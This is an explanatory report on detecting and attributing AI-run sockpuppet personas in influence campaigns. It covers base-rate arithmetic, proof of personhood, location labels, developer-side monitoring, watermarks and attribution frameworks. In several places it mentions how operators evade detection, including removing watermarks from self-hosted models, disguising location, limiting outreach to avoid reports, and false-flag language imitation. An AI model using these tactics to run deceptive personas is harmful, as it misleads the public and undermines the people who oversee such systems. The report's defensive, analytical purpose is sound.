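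A platform may be able to detect a bought account by comparing its behaviour over time. For example, an account might post about football in Portuguese for six years and then start posting as a nurse in Ohio. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) considers modelling such changes promising because simple measures like follower counts and posting rates have become unreliable. This approach should work against the many accounts that operators reuse for new campaigns, but less well against accounts that have kept the same persona since they were created.

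Platforms can't rely on round-the-clock activity to identify automated accounts, because Two Six Technologies found that more pro-Russian accounts now go quiet for a long stretch each day.

### Inside the conversation

Maria can ask Beth for proof that she is real, which detection software cannot do. A request for proof was enough to end Alice Donovan's correspondence with CounterPunch. A real nurse from Dayton could suggest meeting Beth for coffee, and people who work in the same hospitals would soon notice if she had never heard of a well-known ward. Live face-swapping has made video calls less conclusive, but an AI persona still cannot meet anyone in person. Small slips in the text are weaker evidence, since real people forget names too.

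Unlike Maria, the platform can see Beth's other friendships. Each persona in the levy campaign has about seven friends like Maria. It seems natural for the levy to come up in the second month of a single conversation, but less natural if all seven conversations reach it in the same week. Even when messages are encrypted, the platform can usually see how many strangers an account has approached, how many replied and how quickly the account answers.

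Approaching strangers is also risky for the operator, because they may report the persona. Suppose that one stranger in 200 does so (an invented rate). If each of the 850 personas approached 350 people, each would have a 17 per cent chance (0.995³⁵⁰) of receiving no reports, and about 700 would receive at least one. A persona that approached only ten people would have a 95 per cent chance of receiving none. Relationship-building is therefore easier to notice when an operator uses it to win votes in bulk than when a persona courts a single adviser to a state senator.

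Platforms can't remove every reported account, because people also report real users who annoy them, and campaigners report their opponents. But reports take platforms little effort to collect, and La Gatta and colleagues' results suggest that they add information that software misses.

### One million accounts

Even an accurate detector can flag more genuine users than AI personas when personas are rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 0.5 per cent are AI personas, and its software catches 90 per cent of the personas and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine users. The software would flag 4,500 personas and 9,950 genuine users.

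| | AI personas | Genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 |

Of the 14,450 accounts the software flags, 4,500 are personas, so its precision is 31 per cent. The rest belong to real people. If personas were ten times rarer, precision would drop to 4 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision with the original share of personas, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

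Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. With the numbers above, more than two-thirds of the accounts with labelled posts would belong to genuine users, who might have trouble clearing their names. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people could falsely accuse opponents of being bots to discredit them.

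Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9 per cent of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of other posts. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, but on a large platform even a small gap affects many people.

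Networks are easier to judge than single accounts because the platform can combine evidence from several accounts. Suppose the million accounts form 500,000 pairs, and the platform knows from login records that each pair has a single owner. As before, 0.5 per cent of the pairs, or 2,500, are personas. The software flags both accounts in 2,025 of those pairs, or 81 per cent (90 per cent of 90 per cent). It also flags both accounts in about 50 of the 497,500 genuine pairs, or 0.01 per cent. Counting only the pairs in which both accounts are flagged raises the same software's precision from 31 to 98 per cent.

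That calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. If it mistakes one nurse's clipped style for a machine's, it will probably do the same with her second account. The Telegram channels that relayed the same sources show that a whole community can look suspicious at once. Still, a network gives investigators more to check. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that comparing accounts can reveal coordination that is hidden when researchers study each one alone. One confirmed fake can also lead investigators to the rest. Yang and Menczer started with a few careless accounts and found more than a thousand through the three websites that fox8 promoted.

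Investigators get none of this help from a single persona like Beth with no related accounts, but one persona also can't win many votes. Schroeder and colleagues expect detection to make operations more complicated and costly, but not to stop every swarm. It should most hinder operators who need hundreds of personas.

### Detection by the model's developer

An AI developer that can see the prompts behind a persona such as Beth doesn't have to guess from a 40-word text whether a machine wrote it. The developer also has less need for a similarity network, because hundreds of persona descriptions may arrive through one customer's account. The developer is therefore probably in the best position to catch a persona early.

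AI developers also get false alarms, because games and companion apps send a character description and stored memories with every request, just as influence operations do. To work out which characters are deceiving people, a developer has to monitor what all its customers write, including people who use a chatbot for private matters.

Platforms could pass more leads to developers if they knew which model had written a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of stories and articles written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the best rate was 35 per cent, and Opus 5.5 usually mistook texts by the open-weight model Kimi K3 for Claude's. The texts tested were also much longer than a private message.

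Some developers can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can recognise. This makes the false alarm rate easy to calculate, but Janga and Zhan point out that the pattern is harder to recognise in short texts. Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove the watermark.

### Country labels

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where each account is based. Users soon noticed that many accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump seemed to be in other countries. The label only helps readers check a persona's claimed location. If a profile mentions Dayton but the label shows Russia, readers have good reason to doubt the persona, however well the model writes its posts.

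A location label that matches a persona's claimed location proves much less than a mismatch does. Many operations target the operators' own countries, so the label would match if an Ohio consultancy invented an Ohio nurse. Foreign operators can also disguise where they connect from. The labels may therefore expose careless operators while making more careful operators' personas look more trustworthy.

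Labels can also be wrong about honest users, such as those who travel or use a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. A wrong label is an annoyance for most people, but an exile who says she is writing from abroad could be accused of lying. A government could also learn from a correct label that an anonymous critic is still in the country.

### Proof of personhood

A stricter approach is to make users prove that they are human. In a typical scheme, a person shows an identity document or has a biometric scan once, and an issuer checks that they haven't registered before, then gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, a platform can confirm that the credential is valid without learning the user's name, which would allow the verified but anonymous posting that Schroeder and colleagues favour.

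Unlike the other methods, this doesn't depend on how convincing Beth is. If each person could verify only one account, the levy campaign would need credentials from 850 real people. If people rented theirs out for $100 each, the campaign would pay another $85,000, doubling what it pays for accounts. Each time a platform removed a persona, the operator would also have to find another person.

The credential shows only that a person once registered, not that the person writes the messages. An employee could verify an account and let a model run it. Verified accounts can also be transferred or hacked, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms repeat the check periodically.

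They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar a month per account, the levy campaign would pay $1,700 for its 850 personas over two months, a negligible expense, while a farm of 200,000 bots would pay $400,000. A fee would therefore discourage mass posting much more than relationship-building.

These schemes would exclude some genuine users, which is a serious objection to them. Millions of people online have no identity documents. A check that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine users would shut out 9,950 people on the platform in the earlier example, as many as the detection software wrongly flagged. A leak of biometric data would also be dangerous, because nobody can replace a fingerprint or an iris.

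Anonymous credentials may protect people less than they seem to. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, and it named the right username for 69 per cent of them from the writing alone. It did far worse with people whose writing it had seen little of. A dissident who has published a lot under her own name could therefore be recognised by her style even if her credential were perfectly anonymous. Having AI rewrite her posts would hide her style only partly, and would make a text detector more likely to misclassify them as machine-generated.

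## How operations are attributed

To attribute the levy campaign, an investigator would have to establish whether Beth's account is fake, whether the same people run other accounts, and who those people work for. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others, though news stories often treat all three as a single discovery. The 404 accounts that posted through the Backfire Trump app in 2018 acted together, but nothing suggests they were fake. An investigator can also know which company runs a network without knowing who hired it.

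The answers usually become less certain as the investigation goes on. Suppose investigators are 99 per cent sure that Beth is fake. If she is, they are 95 per cent sure that one operator runs her and 40 other nurses. If that is also true, they are 80 per cent sure that the operator is a particular consultancy in Columbus, and if it is, they are 50 per cent sure that a particular taxpayers' group is paying it. The chance that all of this is right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 38 per cent. A report that the taxpayers' group paid for the fake nurses would probably be wrong, even though the nurses are almost certainly fake.

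The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, uses the term "Information Manipulation Set" for a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that seem to come from one source, whether or not anyone knows who that is. Of the 540 incidents that EEAS (2026) recorded in 2025, it attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It left the other 65 per cent, about 350 incidents, unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

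EEAS also sorted about 3,000 of the channels it saw most often. Official state channels made up 2.5 per cent, state-controlled outlets 7 per cent and state-linked channels 4.5 per cent. The remaining 86 per cent were "state-aligned", meaning they behave like the others and spread the same messages. EUvsDisinfo, the service's project on disinformation, explains that analysts can't necessarily attribute these to a state. Some of their owners may simply agree with Moscow or Beijing.

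### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

In 2022, Pamment and Smith proposed a framework for attribution in a joint report for NATO StratCom COE and Hybrid CoE, a centre that studies hybrid threats. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), Smith, Pamment and colleagues tested it on real campaigns. The table adapts their types of evidence to the levy campaign.

| Evidence | What investigators examine | Example |
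|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain registrations, IP addresses, hosting, payments | Forty nurses' accounts log in from one office |
| Behavioural | Posting times, sharing patterns, tactics | All the nurses raise the levy in the same week |
| Contextual | Content, language, political timing, who benefits | The nurses repeat a campaign group's arguments |
| Human or legal | Informants, employees, records obtained by warrant | A former employee hands over an invoice |

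Smith and colleagues distinguish between open sources, proprietary data such as a platform's login records, and classified intelligence. They include human and legal sources, such as informants and data obtained by warrant, in classified intelligence rather than treating them as a separate type. They also add a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish. For example, a government may withhold its findings to protect an informant, and a small research group may fear a lawsuit.

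Most technical clues have innocent explanations. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the website behind a false story that Ukraine had forcibly deported children to Spain. Its owner had registered it anonymously with a Russian company, and it shared an IP address with about 1,700 other sites, but the same is true of many harmless websites. The site's ownership was stronger evidence, because it belonged to a foundation already associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin.

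A clue is useful to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than another:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if one operator runs both sites / chance if different operators do)

Suppose investigators start with a 20 per cent chance that two sites have the same operator, or odds of 1 to 4. If a shared hosting company is twice as likely when the operator is the same, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If the sites instead share a Google Analytics account, and that is 900 times as likely when the operator is the same, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 225 to 1, or more than 99 per cent. These ratios are invented, but they show why some clues count for much more than others. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for websites helping the Russian broadcaster RT get around EU sanctions, it required at least two technical matches for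 each site, such as an IP address and an analytics account.

Payments are often the best evidence of who is responsible for an operation, but outside researchers can rarely see them. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend basing attribution on independent evidence from at least two categories. Their main example is a campaign in late 2023 that portrayed Ukraine's leaders as corrupt. Telegram channels posted the same material within minutes of each other, a group called the Digital Army of Russia gave out instructions, and the messages matched Russian state media. Smith and colleagues attributed the campaign to Russia with high confidence, although they had no contracts or payment records.

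Part of that reasoning is circular. The analysts identified pro-Kremlin incidents by their messages and the channels that spread them, so it isn't surprising that the messages matched the Kremlin's. The instructions are better evidence because they don't depend on how the analysts chose the incidents.

### What "high confidence" means

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses three levels of confidence, taken from American intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that good information supports a solid judgement, which could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks quality or corroboration. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

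These definitions describe the evidence, not the probability of being right. Smith and colleagues match such labels to numerical ranges, with "high" covering 60 to 79 per cent and "very high" covering 80 to 100. Yet they label their own finding on the corruption campaign "high" and give it a likelihood of at least 80 per cent. Readers therefore can't safely compare "high confidence" across two reports unless both define the term.

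A confidence label may apply to only one claim within an attribution. Anthropic had only low confidence that the person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency itself, but it expressed no such doubt that the operation served Chinese government interests.

Smith and colleagues rated the state's role on a ten-step scale that Healey designed for cyberattacks. It runs from governments that try to stop an operation to those that carry it out with their own staff. In the middle, a state may encourage an operation by repeating its claims, shape it through informal contacts, coordinate it by giving technical help, or order it outright. Smith and colleagues placed the corruption campaign between "shaped" and "coordinated" because they had no proof that Russian officials commanded it.

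### How investigators reached their conclusions

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, the French advertising agency, partly through their infrastructure. Someone in France had registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran behind a single deployment, which led back to one operator account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Real newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency can also publish near-identical articles at the same time, so the timing would be weak evidence without the shared hosting.

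Anthropic knows much less about LKM's customers and couldn't confirm who they were. It suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict, partly because the sites published 318 articles about Congo that typically supported its government, though these made up under 4 per cent of the network's articles. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

**Users who named their employers.** Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. One worked on plans for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body, and the documents carried its branding. Users can lie to a chatbot, but Anthropic also found public information confirming some of these users' roles.

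The case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, researchers who investigate Russia's Wagner Group. Anthropic then reviewed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who was using Claude to write scripts for a local radio station. The researchers had reported that Wagner created and funded the station. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023.

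Anthropic could see the scripts being written and the researchers knew the people involved, so neither could easily have made the whole case alone. Their findings weren't fully independent, because Anthropic learned where to look from the tip.

**Reused images.** OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who produced cartoons attacking American trade policy. An X account that posted one of the cartoons had also posted images of President Marcos of the Philippines. Accounts from Nine-emdash Line, an earlier operation of Chinese origin, had shared the same images. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations". A different operator could have copied the images, or one client could have sent them to two contractors.

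OpenAI was more willing to connect the cartoon accounts to the X accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. Accounts from the two groups interacted repeatedly and quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably one network, but it couldn't establish which institution the operators worked for.

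The table shows how far Anthropic got in attributing four other operations. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a party now out of power.

| Case | Who ran it | Who directed or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One user | UAE government officials, with high confidence |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | At least four people from an exiled group's media outlets | Central direction likely but unverified |
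| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | No proof that the Awami League was involved |
| Tweets praising a Kenyan minister | One unidentified operator | Plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but no organisation identified |

The Bangladeshi and Kenyan cases show why it is risky to infer who sponsored an operation from who benefits from it. A party's supporters may act without asking it, and a contractor may produce samples in the hope of being hired.

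### What AI changes

Language mistakes used to be a good clue to who ran an operation, but models now prevent many of them, as they did in the attempt to recruit informants in Syria. The operator's own language may still appear in the prompts. The people behind the tariff cartoons asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write comments in English, so anyone reading X would see only the English.

Working hours have also become less informative. PeaceData's invented editor worked office hours, but the Bangladeshi operator had a script that could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead, so the videos' publication times wouldn't show when anyone was working.

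Similar writing is now weaker evidence of a common author, because two unrelated operators may use the same model. Microsoft warns that countries also run "false flag" campaigns, designed to look like another country's work. A model could presumably make these easier by imitating the language mistakes that people from that country typically make. Skilled work doesn't necessarily point to a government either. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, and the same is probably true of influence operations that need good translators.

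Hired firms make it harder to identify who commissioned an operation. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) describes a vast network of companies, influencers and other individuals that spreads Chinese propaganda and complicates attribution. Such arrangements are older than language models, but AI allows a small firm to work for many clients at once. The contractor that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran at least four unrelated campaigns through one system. An investigator who read only its posts about Kenya might have concluded that Kenyans ran the operation.

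Operators who use a commercial model leave records with its provider that earlier operators would have kept in their own offices. Investigators once needed a leak or a search warrant to find similar evidence. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the stored instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The people impersonating the Iranian activist shared no account infrastructure, but they followed the same playbook and kept using the phrase "per our contract".

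These records don't help with open-weight models that operators run themselves, because no developer holds them. Even when a developer has the records, it usually publishes only a few details and a conclusion, so outsiders can't check the rest. The records can also be misleading. Someone who wanted to frame the UAE could write instructions naming its officials, and the people behind the Russian campaign Dark Clark took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

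### Did Ukraine silence the bots?

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Donald Trump, the British party Reform UK and the German party AfD. Six of the most widely shared posts drew a total of 6.3 million views, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

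The most often cited chart came from Cloudflare, which handles a large amount of internet traffic. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart doesn't count social media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo next to the chart, which contains no data about the party.

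Graphika checked the claim about the AfD against accounts it already tracked.

| | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 |
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 |

Posts fell by 4 per cent. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent, so this was an ordinary change. Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, which the viral posts hadn't mentioned.

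These figures are good evidence against a mass disappearance. They don't rule out Russian personas in the AfD communities, since the loss of ten among a thousand accounts would hardly be noticeable. A proper test of the claim would require a list of accounts already known to be Russian and a reason to think they depended on Yandex's data centres.

The mistake spread beyond X. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted an unsourced chart showing AfD activity falling by 30 and then 56 per cent. He added that it would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim the next day under a headline saying pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

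Careless attribution can further an operator's aims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes "perception hacking", in which foreign governments use social media to cast doubt on elections, sometimes by promoting claims of interference that never happened. People who believe that a party's supporters are mostly Russian bots may also stop listening to its real supporters.

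### Who can still attribute operations publicly

The United States has closed or cut back several offices that worked on attributing influence operations. According to Lawfare, Congress failed in December 2024 to extend funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, CyberScoop reported. The task force had occasionally passed information to social media companies, and an FBI tip led Facebook to PeaceData in 2020.

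The intelligence agencies' own unit, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, followed in August 2025, when the agencies learned that it would be shrunk and reorganised, according to the think tank FDD (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference. Other offices have since taken over many of its duties, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says this has fragmented the work.

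Universities have lost capacity too. Grey Dynamics' *U.S. Counter-Disinformation Programs' Decline Aids Foreign Influence Operations* lists the closure of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed the GRU's Facebook pages for the Senate. Citizen Lab and researchers at Clemson and Vanderbilt still investigate operations, but Smith and colleagues say that platforms restricted outsiders' access to data in 2024 and 2025. Access to data affects what researchers find. X supplied 88 per cent of the content EEAS recorded in 2025, partly because its data is easier to get.

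American intelligence agencies still assess foreign influence, but the public has recently learned their conclusions second-hand. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) relied on anonymous sources to describe a classified assessment finished in 2025. The agencies had released public versions of their studies of the 2020 and 2022 elections.

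Two Democratic members of Congress, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, disclosed the assessment for the 2026 midterms and said that Russia was trying to harm their party (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They may well be right, but voters couldn't read the evidence.

Congress's access seems to have improved while federal cooperation with states and industry has weakened. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says Warner and Himes reported better access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published a week earlier, cites sources who described the weakening cooperation.

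No single institution has replaced the American units. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relies on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors for a partial view of foreign tactics. Companies also share leads directly, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. But companies choose which cases to publish and have not promised voters that they will keep producing reports.

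European governments have expanded their work. France has VIGINUM, and EEAS has set up an internal Situational Awareness Hub to turn its investigations into early warnings. EEAS counted 51 incidents aimed at the United States in 2025, but it monitors only some regions and languages. In comments published by Hybrid CoE, the team that wrote the framework argued that governments with secret evidence also need outside researchers if they want the public to see their attributions as objective.

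Most of these government bodies look for foreign interference, so they would have little reason to investigate an Ohio consultancy working on an Ohio hospital levy. A platform might connect the consultancy's 850 personas, and an AI developer might find the instructions to oppose the levy, but neither could demand the consultancy's bank records. Finding out who was paying would probably take a court, a regulator with the power to demand documents, or an employee willing to talk.
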